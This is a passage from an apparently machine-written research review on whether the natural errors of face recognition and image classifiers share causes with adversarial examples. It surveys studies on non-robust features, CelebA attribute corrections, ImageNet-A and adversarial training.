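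This undermines the inference from a natural error rate to a nearby error. Suppose that ordinary changes to a face crop have the same typical length as the noise above, 19.4, but are spread evenly over 20 directions instead of 37,632. The standard deviation in each direction is then 4.3. If 1% of these changes cross a flat boundary, the boundary can be as far away as $2.33\times4.3$, or about 10. At that distance, an attacker would have to change pixel values by about 13 levels on average, which is easy to see. The boundary might still be much closer if the network also responds to changes that never occur in real photographs. But that sensitivity would make attacks easier without causing natural errors, so the two failures would have separate causes.

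The noise argument probably fits best when the photograph itself is noisy, such as a grainy picture taken in poor light. If the grain makes the system miss a match, the error is much like those Ford and colleagues studied. Their most direct link to other natural errors is a single example, in which an ordinary misclassified photograph and an attacked image were both classified as "elephant" and lay in the same connected region of errors. However, the attacked image was farther from the starting photograph than the ordinary error was, so the attack wasn't the kind of tiny change that makes adversarial examples surprising.

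Other theorems use the natural error rate directly. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for a simple artificial dataset that the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. Later theorems extend this to any data spread smoothly enough through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, tested this condition on pictures of food, vegetable seeds and AI-generated scenes. They enclosed the images of each class in a box and found that its volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. The images are so concentrated that one prominent theorem's lower limit on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

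Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution across the 192 networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained. High dimension seems to matter, but it is still unclear how much of the effect comes from geometry and how much from the way networks are built.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The noise argument also doesn't explain why networks make errors in noise at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They propose that the underlying cause is training, which rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the right answer, including patterns that mean nothing to people and that a tiny change can reverse.

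They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

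A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this stricter condition.

Their main experiment tested whether such features carry information. The researchers took a training picture, say of a dog, and changed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog, and did the same for the whole training set. Finally, they trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs.

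A classifier was trained on images that had been changed slightly so that another model would assign them to a different class, and each image was labelled with that new class. With the new labels chosen at random, the classifier got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The slight changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

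A companion experiment removed non-robust features from the training pictures by keeping only the features that an adversarially trained network responded to. A network trained normally on these pictures kept 21.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced a network trained on the original pictures to zero. The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will find similar patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

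For face recognition, the account predicts false matches between faces that look different to people. Strangers who happen to share a fine pattern, such as the eyebrow texture in the earlier example, may match despite their different noses and jaws. The volunteers in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* rejected most of the false matches they saw, which fits this prediction but doesn't identify the pattern responsible. Relying on such fragile texture could also cause a false non-match if another camera doesn't record it.

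However, Ilyas and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their experiments show that non-robust features help networks give right answers, but do not show that these features cause wrong ones. The features may even prevent more natural errors than they cause. When the researchers used adversarial training to discourage their use, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. A face recognition network that did not use them might make fewer strange errors but more errors in total.

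Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite examples that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks, and which could not be used to train a good classifier. The patterns are not always entirely invisible to people, either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people who saw adversarial images guessed the computer's answers better than chance. If people can partly see what the network responds to, their judgements of resemblance are a less clean test of the account.

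### Do embeddings rely on the same patterns?

Ilyas and colleagues studied classifiers with fixed lists of answers, and the patterns they found may matter less for embeddings. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures that contained only non-robust features, using several methods. One was contrastive learning, which brings together the embeddings of altered copies of the same picture and pushes other embeddings apart. They then measured a simple classifier's accuracy on the resulting embeddings, as a share of its accuracy when the network had learned from ordinary pictures.

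On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features retained 64.5% of normal accuracy with ordinary labelled training but only 7.4% with contrastive learning. Robust features retained 88.0% and 77.5% respectively. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and found that attacks hardly transferred between training methods. Face recognition falls between the two cases because its training compares embeddings, as contrastive learning does, but also uses labels that say which photographs show the same person. The result therefore weakens the case for non-robust features in face recognition but does not rule them out.

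Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest a different mechanism. A network can represent more features than it has numbers to store them in, provided that few features occur in any one image. The features overlap, so each slightly disturbs the others. These disturbances are small in ordinary images, but an attacker can activate many features at once so that the disturbances add up. If 100 features each disturb the same feature by 0.01, the disturbances typically add up to about 0.1 when their signs are random and 1.0 when an attacker aligns them.

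The researchers tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. Networks with more overlap were easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could measure overlap only indirectly and couldn't change it to test its effect. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this mechanism to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. In an artificial dataset with known features, adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones, which left fewer features to store and so less overlap.

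Overlap could make a face embedding easy to attack without causing many natural errors, because the disturbances rarely align in ordinary photographs. Work by Salvatore and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion, and it is closer to face verification because it includes an embedding with a cosine threshold. They studied CLIP, a network that gives pictures and their descriptions similar embeddings, and searched for images that scored at least 0.6 with a description such as "a photo of a bedroom". Natural pictures typically score only about 0.3 with such simple descriptions. The accepted images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, and they looked like noise. The result was the same when the description was a meaningless string of letters.

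If the images a network accepts fill nearly all of the available space, every photograph is close to some of them. This would explain why attacks need such small changes. It doesn't explain why a photograph of one person matches another person, because cameras don't produce pictures that look like noise. Also, CLIP compares pictures with text, so the size of the accepted region may differ when the reference is a face.

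*Beyond Decision Boundaries* (2026) argues that systems based on embeddings have fundamentally different weaknesses from classifiers, because an attack can disturb the whole arrangement of similarities. Its evidence is an attack that reduced the accuracy of Markmatch, a verification system, from 95.4% to 38.6%. This shows a serious weakness but not a different cause, because for any single pair, a threshold on the score is still a boundary that an image can cross.

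Theoretical work also supports treating accuracy and vulnerability as separate quantities. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) divides a simple classifier's errors under attack into images it already misjudged and images it judged correctly but that an attacker can alter enough to cause an error. The second group also depends on how much room the classifier gives an attacker, so natural errors alone don't determine how easily an attack succeeds.

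### Missing information and real resemblance

Many natural errors may be explainable without hidden patterns. If blur removes the details that distinguish two people, their photographs can become almost identical, and no network or human reviewer could reliably tell them apart. *Peepers & Pixels* notes that strong blur or very low resolution can raise the rate of false positives in searches. An extreme pose hides part of the face, and an old passport photograph does not show how its owner looks now. Lookalikes can be hard to tell apart even in excellent photographs because their faces really are similar.

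Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, asked 73 users of face recognition about such failures. Thirty-five said a system had mistaken them for someone else, and 59 said a system had failed to recognise them. The users were recalling any failure at any time, so these figures don't give an error rate. The researchers list lighting, image quality, camera angle, expression and make-up as contributing factors, but point out that these are always present while errors are rare. They think the direct cause is how the network responds to these factors, and they conclude from their experiments that networks distinguish two faces by a small subset of features.

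This conclusion is compatible with both explanations. If a network relies on only a few features, a shadow over one of them could cause a natural error, and an attacker could target the same features. But the features might be visible ones, such as the shape of the eyes, and need not be fragile in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

Visible features can also mislead a network. *NatADiff* (2025) links the ordinary errors of image classifiers to misleading cues in an object's surroundings, and notes that different classifiers often misjudge the same pictures. Face recognition systems crop out most of the background, but similar glasses or hairstyles might mislead them in the same way. Such an error would come from what the network has learned, but people could see its cause, and a tiny change to the image might not correct it.

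Poor photographs could still be easier to attack simply because their scores tend to lie closer to the threshold. The accounts differ on how much of this extra vulnerability remains after a researcher controls for distance from the threshold.

### Predictions that can separate the accounts

The table compares the three main accounts. Overlapping features and large regions of accepted images would make attacks easier, but neither gives a clear reason to expect more natural errors.

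| What a researcher could observe | Errors in noise | Non-robust features | Missing information or resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar falsely matched faces look to people | No prediction | Often unlike, even in sharp photographs | Alike, or too unclear to judge |
| Pairs with equal score margins | Pairs that fail more often in noise are easier to attack | Pairs that fail more often on new photographs are easier to attack | Ease of attack doesn't predict natural errors |
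| Errors that two networks share | No prediction | More common when attacks transfer between the networks | Common for poor photographs and lookalikes, whether or not attacks transfer |
| Effect of better photographs | Fewer errors if the photographs contain less noise | Many false matches between unlike faces remain | Fewer errors from blur and pose, but lookalikes remain difficult |
| Effect of adversarial training | Fewer errors on noisy photographs | Fewer false matches between unlike faces, but possibly more errors in total | Little change |

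## Misclassified face photographs that a small change corrects

*Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (Andras Rozsa, Manuel Günther, Ethan Rudd and Terrance Boult, 2016) describes an early experiment that reversed the usual attack. The researchers started with face photographs that a network misclassified and looked for changes, too small for people to notice, that would correct the error. In one example, a network classified a man as a woman until they imperceptibly altered his picture. The paper introduced the name "natural adversarial samples" for misclassified photographs that can be corrected this way. Hendrycks and colleagues later used a similar name, "natural adversarial examples", for unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. *Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018) added another type of network and a stronger search.

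### The experiment

The networks answered yes-or-no questions about a single photograph, such as whether the person was male, young or bald, but did not identify anyone. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity pictures labelled for 40 such attributes. The researchers trained a separate network for each attribute and also tested a joint network that gave all 40 answers at once. Each answer depends on an output $f(x)$, which training pushes towards 1 if the attribute is present and −1 if it is absent, and an output above zero means yes.

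On new photographs, the separate networks' answers differed from the labels 9.20% of the time, and the joint network's answers 9.06% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have produced an error rate of 19.96%.

To change an answer, the researchers developed the fast flipping attribute method, which moves the output towards zero and then past it. For a network with one output, the altered image is

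$$x'=x-\epsilon\,f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The step lowers a positive output and raises a negative one. The method doesn't need the correct label, so it works the same way on right and wrong answers. It changes the most influential pixels the most, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount.

A line search then keeps enlarging the step size $\epsilon$ until the answer changes, and narrows down the smallest value that works. The researchers also used a slower, iterative version.

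The researchers counted a change as imperceptible if the original and altered images had a similarity of at least 0.95. Their measure first lines up the two images, so that slight shifts and rotations don't count, and then compares their structure. They applied the method to 1,000 randomly chosen training photographs. Each photograph had 40 attributes to classify, which made 40,000 decisions in total. The separate networks got 3,790 of these wrong, and the joint network got 2,712 wrong.

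| Networks and search | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, line search | 72.6% | 36.6% | 4.6 |
| Separate, iterative | 75.3% | 59.7% | 2.1 |
| Joint, line search | 95.0% | 44.0% | 24 |
| Joint, iterative | 94.6% | 73.8% | 6.2 |

The odds of correcting an error are the share of errors corrected divided by the share not corrected. With the line search on the separate networks, they are 0.726/0.274, or 2.65. The odds of reversing a correct decision are 0.366/0.634, or 0.58, so the odds ratio is 2.65/0.58, or 4.6. The joint network's odds ratio is much higher, at 24, mostly because the share of errors corrected, 95%, is so close to 100%. In both cases, the line search changed wrong answers about twice as often as right ones.

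### How much of the gap comes from the method

Switching to the iterative version of the search narrowed the gap, because it barely increased the share of errors corrected but reversed many more correct decisions. Some of the original gap therefore arose because the weaker search missed small enough changes that would have reversed correct decisions.

The search also failed on some errors for reasons unrelated to distance. With no limit on how visible the change could be, the iterative version corrected only 75.4% of the separate networks' errors. These networks give both answers on real photographs, so a boundary between the answers must exist, but the search did not always reach it. On the separate networks, the line search found no adversarial images for some attributes, such as wavy hair, though it could flip most photographs for others, such as "big nose" and "young".

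This variation can also make the totals misleading, because they pool all 40 attributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network makes 200 errors about noses and 10 about eyeglasses in 1,000 photographs. The search flips 90% of all answers about noses and 10% of all answers about eyeglasses, right or wrong. Within each attribute, errors are as easy to flip as correct decisions. Yet in the pooled totals, the search flips 86% of errors (181 of 210) and 46% of correct decisions (819 of 1,790), an odds ratio of 7.4. This objection applies less to the joint network, because the search could flip almost every attribute. The 40,000 decisions also come from only 1,000 photographs, so a confidence interval that treated the decisions as independent would be too narrow.

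### Errors as near misses

Rozsa and colleagues did not compare errors with correct decisions that had equally strong outputs, so the score margin could still explain the remaining gap. When they applied a stricter similarity cutoff of 0.99, the iterative search still corrected 73.5% of the separate networks' errors but reversed only 47.0% of their correct decisions. The gap was thus clearest when the change had to be tiny, as one would expect if many errors lay just across the decision boundary, where margins are small.

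The male-or-female classifier that Bennette and colleagues tested also used CelebA. At equal confidence, it made more errors on easily changed photographs, which suggests that the margin may not fully explain these errors. However, its accuracy had dropped from 98% to 81%, mainly because the test photographs were grey, so many of its errors would not have occurred on the original pictures.

Experiments on other kinds of image show that a high correction rate proves little by itself, because equally small changes can also make correct decisions wrong. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) studied how someone could hide a bad classifier's faults by secretly altering the test images. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 94.4% on the unaltered images.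 Helpful changes raised it to 100%, and hostile changes lowered it to zero.

Another network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 90% noisy labels, was right 9.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Small, helpful changes again raised its accuracy to 100%, even though its errors came from training that taught it nothing useful.

When Tao and colleagues used adversarial training, the network's errors on CIFAR-10 were again easier to change than its correct decisions. Their accuracy figures imply that small changes could correct about 81% of the errors and reverse about 38% of the correct decisions, an odds ratio of nearly 7. On Tiny-ImageNet, where a correction has to reach one particular class out of 200, the corresponding figures were 47% and 53%, so the errors were no longer easier to change.

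Misclassified images were easier to push into their correct class than into another chosen class. The networks had apparently detected evidence for the correct class but scored a wrong one slightly higher. Such narrow errors would be easy to correct whatever had caused them.

The cause of an error may be visible in the photograph. Qiu and colleagues looked at mugshot-style photographs that three gender classifiers all got wrong, and suggested that unusual hair length and poor exposure might be responsible. On 56,245 photographs of African-American men, the classifiers made 440, 1,053 and 913 errors, and 169 photographs were misclassified by all three. If their errors were unrelated, they would probably not have shared any. Several networks may misclassify a man because of his long hair, and an invisible change to his photograph might still correct each of them, so finding a tiny correction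 doesn't mean that a tiny pattern caused the error.

### Doubtful labels

Some of the "errors" may have been right answers. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) describes a later check of the CelebA labels, in which Günther and Boult took part. Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the photographs, and they agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about "young" on 169 photographs, "big nose" on 286, "attractive" on 377 and "high cheekbones" on 512, which is about as often as if they had tossed coins for that last attribute.

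The published labels also contradict one another. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face pictures, and in 343 of them the two copies had different labels for "big nose". Many labels were wrong even for clearly defined attributes such as "bald", where the researchers judged 43% of the labels they checked to be mistaken. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compared CelebA's labels with human judgements and put the labels' overall accuracy at 85%.

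Doubtful labels could distort the result in either direction. A network may reasonably give a borderline face an output near zero, and if the label is on the other side, the photograph counts as an easily corrected error. This would widen the gap between errors and correct decisions. But if a clearly bald man is labelled "not bald", the network's output may be right and far from zero, so his photograph would count as an error that is hard to correct. If the search did succeed on that photograph, the experiment would record an ordinary adversarial attack as a correction.

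"Male" would be a better attribute for a repeat of the experiment. The two people disagreed about it on only 23 of 1,000 photographs, and its labels differed in 12 of the 5,068 pairs of copies of the same face.

### Why further training left many errors in place

Rozsa and colleagues expected the networks to learn these photographs eventually, reasoning that if a tiny change to the image was enough to correct the error, a small adjustment to the network should be too. They compared the separate networks after two passes through the training photographs with the same networks at the end of training, which took between two and ten passes.

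After two passes, the line search could correct 2,918 errors. By the end, a small change could still correct 1,639 of these. The networks now classified another 1,048 correctly, and the remaining 231 were still errors but the search could no longer correct them with an imperceptible change. There were also 1,114 correctable errors that were not in the original set.

The researchers suggest that a network can't easily repair such a local fault because it applies the same filters across the whole image, so adjusting a filter for one spot changes its response everywhere else. Bad labels are a simpler explanation for some cases. If a bald man is labeled as having hair, a network that has learned to recognize bald heads will tend to keep classifying him as bald, which is correct. Some networks also had little or no further training. The one for "narrow eyes" had already finished after two passes,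 so all of its correctable errors automatically counted as survivors.

Mickisch and colleagues saw more progress in their classifiers of small pictures, where the boundary eventually moved past many of the images that were misclassified at first. The classifiers then got those images right, but the images still lay very close to the boundary. A correct decision that is easily reversed may therefore have recently been an error, at least for photographs used in training. A deployed face recognition system mostly processes photographs of people who were not in its training data, so this process can't link its errors to its weaknesses as directly.

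### Similar accuracy, different weakness

The joint network was slightly more accurate than the separate networks but easier to fool. The iterative search reversed 73.8% of the joint network's correct decisions, compared with 59.7% for the separate networks. Retraining the separate networks with softmax loss, a standard measure of mistakes for classifiers, also made them easier to fool. Their error rate on new photographs was almost unchanged at 9.30%, but the number of correct decisions that the line search could reverse rose from 13,268 to 21,218. Vulnerability can evidently change a lot while the number of natural errors stays almost the same.

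Comparisons of larger sets of networks on ImageNet photographs disagree on whether more accurate networks are more robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports that the more accurate of 18 networks were generally less robust. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a study by Rozsa and colleagues found the opposite among eight networks.

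When Rozsa and colleagues altered photographs to flip the joint network's prediction for "goatee", "mustache" or "sideburns", its prediction for "no beard" also changed in more than 70% of cases. Changes aimed at "bald", "gray hair" or "double chin" often flipped "big nose". The network had apparently learned that these attributes go together, and the attacks used this association. The same association could cause natural errors, such as predicting a big nose for a bald man with a small one, but the researchers did not test whether the network's natural errors followed this pattern.

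### From attributes to identity

Even a firm result about attributes might not carry over to face recognition. The comparison of gender errors with recognition errors by Qiu and colleagues covered about 127,000 photographs, three gender classifiers and two recognition systems. These are the average shifts in similarity score with Microsoft's classifier and ArcFace:

| Group | Non-mated pairs, one photograph misclassified | Non-mated pairs, both misclassified | Mated pairs of people with at least one misclassified photograph |
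|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men | −0.002 | +0.049 | −0.030 |
| White men | −0.006 | +0.016 | −0.038 |
| African-American women | −0.011 | +0.016 | −0.013 |
| White women | −0.007 | +0.012 | −0.008 |

The shifts for non-mated pairs are relative to the average of all non-mated pairs in the group, and those for mated pairs are relative to people whose photographs the classifier always got right. Qiu and colleagues conclude that, overall, a misclassified photograph is slightly less likely than others to be in a false match and more likely to be in a false non-match.

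Mated pairs scored lower with every combination of classifier, recognition system and group. Non-mated pairs with one misclassified photograph scored below average in 22 of 24 combinations. Both exceptions involved white women and the open-source classifier. The increase for pairs with two misclassified photographs was less consistent, and scores fell in four of the twelve combinations that used the commercial recognition system.

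These are average scores, but false matches come from the highest scores, where even a small shift can matter. If non-mated scores followed a normal curve with the standard deviation of 0.11 that Parlayıcı and colleagues measured on other photographs, a drop of 0.011 in the average would cut an FMR of one in a million by about 40%. Real scores may not follow that curve so far from the average, and Qiu and colleagues did not report the false match rate for each type of pair.

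Their findings nevertheless make it risky to treat attribute errors as a substitute for recognition errors. Photographs with correctable gender errors might be informative about false non-matches, but they seem to be a poor guide to false matches.

The *AdaptaFace* system (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses small corrective changes to help people with motor impairments control a device with facial movements that standard software often fails to recognise. It adds computed noise to the live camera picture so that the unchanged recognition software registers the intended command. Sixteen participants completed 90.5% of the required actions with this help and 59.7% without it.

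The system also worked for gestures that the software had no category for. In one such condition, completion rose from 27.9% to 82.4% because the noise made the software classify the person's movement as a different one. The same technique can therefore correct a recogniser's errors or cause them. The trial used one model to compute the noise and classify the result, and separate tests found weaker effects on other recognisers, so the corrections seem to depend on the details of a particular network.

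No later study appears to have repeated the experiment of Rozsa and colleagues for identity recognition. The same group also studied deliberate attacks on identity embeddings, but that work did not address the correction of natural errors. It remains unknown whether real false matches and false non-matches are easier to reverse than correct decisions with the same score margin.

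## Natural and engineered errors in general image recognition

Most direct comparisons of natural and engineered errors involve classifiers of everyday objects. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, the best-known collection of natural errors. It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers got wrong, regardless of whether a tiny change could correct the error.

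### Photographs chosen because classifiers fail

The researchers chose 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded pictures with matching labels from iNaturalist, Flickr and other websites, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if a network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could occur, then selected clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the network tests, 1,452 reached the shortlist and 80 entered the collection.

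Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet pictures right for the classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, a new ResNet-50 trained from scratch got 2.17%, where guessing would give 0.5%. DenseNet-121, a different design, got about 2%. DeiT-base, a larger network of a newer type called a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. The researchers estimated that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

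The errors transfer between models, as adversarial noise often does, but this doesn't show that the two share a cause. The filter accepts a photograph whether the network fails because of an odd background, an unusual colour or a fine pattern that nobody can see. After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers attributed many errors to visible cues. For example, networks associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. The 15% cutoff also removed many near misses, the errors that tiny changes correct most easily.

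Natural and engineered errors may also transfer differently between networks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 18 classifiers, in which most computed noise fooled only networks of the same family. Their own photographs lowered the accuracy of every family they tested.

Adversarial training reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%. Such training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in pixel values, which doesn't stop it from mistaking a snowy scene for a shovel. Both scores are close to guessing, though, so adversarial training could have reduced milder natural errors without raising accuracy on ImageNet-A. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve accuracy on the other 20%, so the errors probably don't share one simple cause that a network can quickly unlearn.

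### Errors from camera noise

In another experiment, the researchers filmed motionless objects with a fixed camera, so that almost nothing varied between frames except the camera's noise, and classified each frame. A network trained to identify diatoms, a kind of algae, misclassified 33 of 90 nearly identical microscope frames. (The researchers also give a rate of 63%, which doesn't match that count.) HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the network's predicted labels, fooled it on 69 of the 90. When the researchers filmed a ballpoint pen with a webcam, an ImageNet classifier's top prediction was "revolver" on 60% of the frames.

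They compared the two kinds of change by Euclidean distance and by image-quality measures designed to approximate human vision. The attacks generally needed smaller changes than those introduced by camera noise. For the pen, natural and computed errors also tended to produce the same wrong labels, such as "paddle" and "speedboat". The researchers concluded that adversarial examples occur without an attacker and that defences should also cover natural noise.

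But they had moved the pen around until the classifier's answer began to flicker, so the picture was very close to a decision boundary. When a boundary is that close, random noise and attacks that cross it will often move the picture into the same neighbouring class. The result fits Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise, but the small margin alone could explain it. A face recognition gate that uses live video could likewise flicker between match and non-match when a traveller's score is close to the threshold.

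### One detector for both kinds

Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a detector trained on natural adversarial images would catch artificial ones, and vice versa. They used 3,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 3,000 images of each of eight adversarial types. Two types were natural: ImageNet-A and a version of it with less background clutter. Three came from standard attacks, including DeepFool and projected gradient descent, and three from changes to colour or to the image's own noise. They trained detectors based on five network designs to separate clean images from one adversarial type, then tested them on the others.

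Each result is an AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. With the VGG16 design, a detector trained on ImageNet-A scored 93.7% on the less cluttered version but only 52% to 57% on the three standard attacks. Across all five designs, detectors trained on natural examples scored between 52% and 65% on those attacks. Detectors trained on the attacks transferred somewhat better, scoring 55% to 76% on ImageNet-A.

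Agarwal and colleagues see a possible connection in these results, mainly between the natural examples and the changes to colour and noise. The evidence for a link with standard attacks is weak. The clean photographs came from ImageNet and the natural errors from other websites, so a detector could score well by recognising differences in subject, framing or image processing. A better test would include correctly classified photographs from those same websites.

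### Training against one kind and testing on the other

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained networks to resist either adversarial examples or common distortions, then tested them on the other. They used ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet pictures into five broad groups, such as birds and dogs, and chose ten common distortions. Their robustness score is accuracy on distorted pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means that the distortion doesn't reduce accuracy.

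A network trained on all ten distortions averaged 0.97 on them, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network. Both networks scored 0.02 against the fast gradient sign method with white-box access. Four adversarially trained networks scored between 0.41 and 0.62 against that attack but still averaged 0.84 or 0.85 on the common distortions. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

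The equal averages conceal large differences between distortions:

| Distortion | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Shifted position | 0.89 | 0.81–0.83 |

Adversarial training improved performance on noisy and blurred images but worsened it on other distortions, so "independent" describes the average effect better than the effect on each distortion. If face recognition networks behave similarly, adversarial training might reduce errors on grainy or blurred photographs but increase them under unusual lighting.

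Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, ran 320 experiments on five image collections and reached a different conclusion. They adjusted an attack and six natural distortions so that each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Adversarial training made the natural distortions more harmful, in some cases doubling the loss of accuracy. Training on natural distortions also helped against the attack, recovering all the lost accuracy on collections of birds and cars and reducing the loss to about 2 or 3 points on two others.

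Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to having matched the strengths. But their attack was also far weaker than the white-box attacks that Laugros and colleagues used, which left an ordinary network with at most 7% of its original accuracy. Training on natural distortions may therefore protect against weak attacks but not strong ones.

### Which ordinary errors adversarial training corrects

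Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for fragile patterns behind errors on unaltered photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 2,140 (18%) of the 11,927 pictures that the ordinary network got wrong. But it misclassified 5,002 that the ordinary network got right, so its overall accuracy was lower (70.4% against 76.1%).

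The researchers argue that fine patterns misled the ordinary network on the 2,140 pictures, which they call "jammed". When they filtered out the finest detail, the network classified 31.8% of these pictures correctly. They also transferred the fine detail of jammed pictures onto pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The wrong answer carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail seems to mislead the network only when combined with the rest of the picture it came from.

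This is some of the best evidence that fragile patterns can cause natural errors as well as prevent them. The 18% figure probably overstates the role of these patterns, because a second ordinary network would also get some of the 11,927 pictures right. Many of the errors may also be near misses, since trimming 2% from the edges of every picture moved 738 pictures out of the jammed group and 873 others into it.

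Networks of different designs mostly had different jammed pictures. Of the pictures that were jammed for at least one of two networks, typically less than 15% were jammed for both, although unrelated groups of this size would share only about 2%. In contrast, ImageNet-A pictures fool many designs. Adversarial training may therefore mainly correct errors specific to one network and leave the widely shared ones.

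Robust networks, which resist small changes to an image, also continue to categorize some images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers gave different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but this was inevitable on average because each choice matched exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust classifiers, which agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

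### Models that compare pictures with words

CLIP, a network that gives pictures and their descriptions similar embeddings, works more like a face recognition system than a standard classifier does. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a lion" and picks the most similar. The list of phrases can change without retraining.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of CLIP. The TeCoA and FARE methods adversarially train a finished CLIP model on ImageNet pictures. The researchers' own model, ΔCLIP, was adversarially trained from the start on a much larger collection of web images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The attack could change each pixel value by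 up to 4 levels out of 255.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 77.5 | 71.7 |
| FARE | 70.8 | 35.4 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 | 42.5 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 46.1 | 63.3 |

Ordinary CLIP did best on the difficult natural photographs but classified no images correctly under adversarial attack. Part of its lead on ImageNet-A comes from larger input images, but a version that takes smaller images still scored 70.8%. Evidently, a model can do well on unusual photographs without any resistance to adversarial noise.

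It is harder to tell whether adversarial training caused the losses on natural photographs. The extra training for TeCoA and FARE also used only ImageNet pictures, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this made the models overfit. A fair control would give CLIP the same extra training on unaltered ImageNet pictures. ΔCLIP avoided much of the loss, but it is a larger model with different training data. The data matter a great deal, since an ordinary CLIP model trained on another web collection scored only 46.5% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as ΔCLIP.

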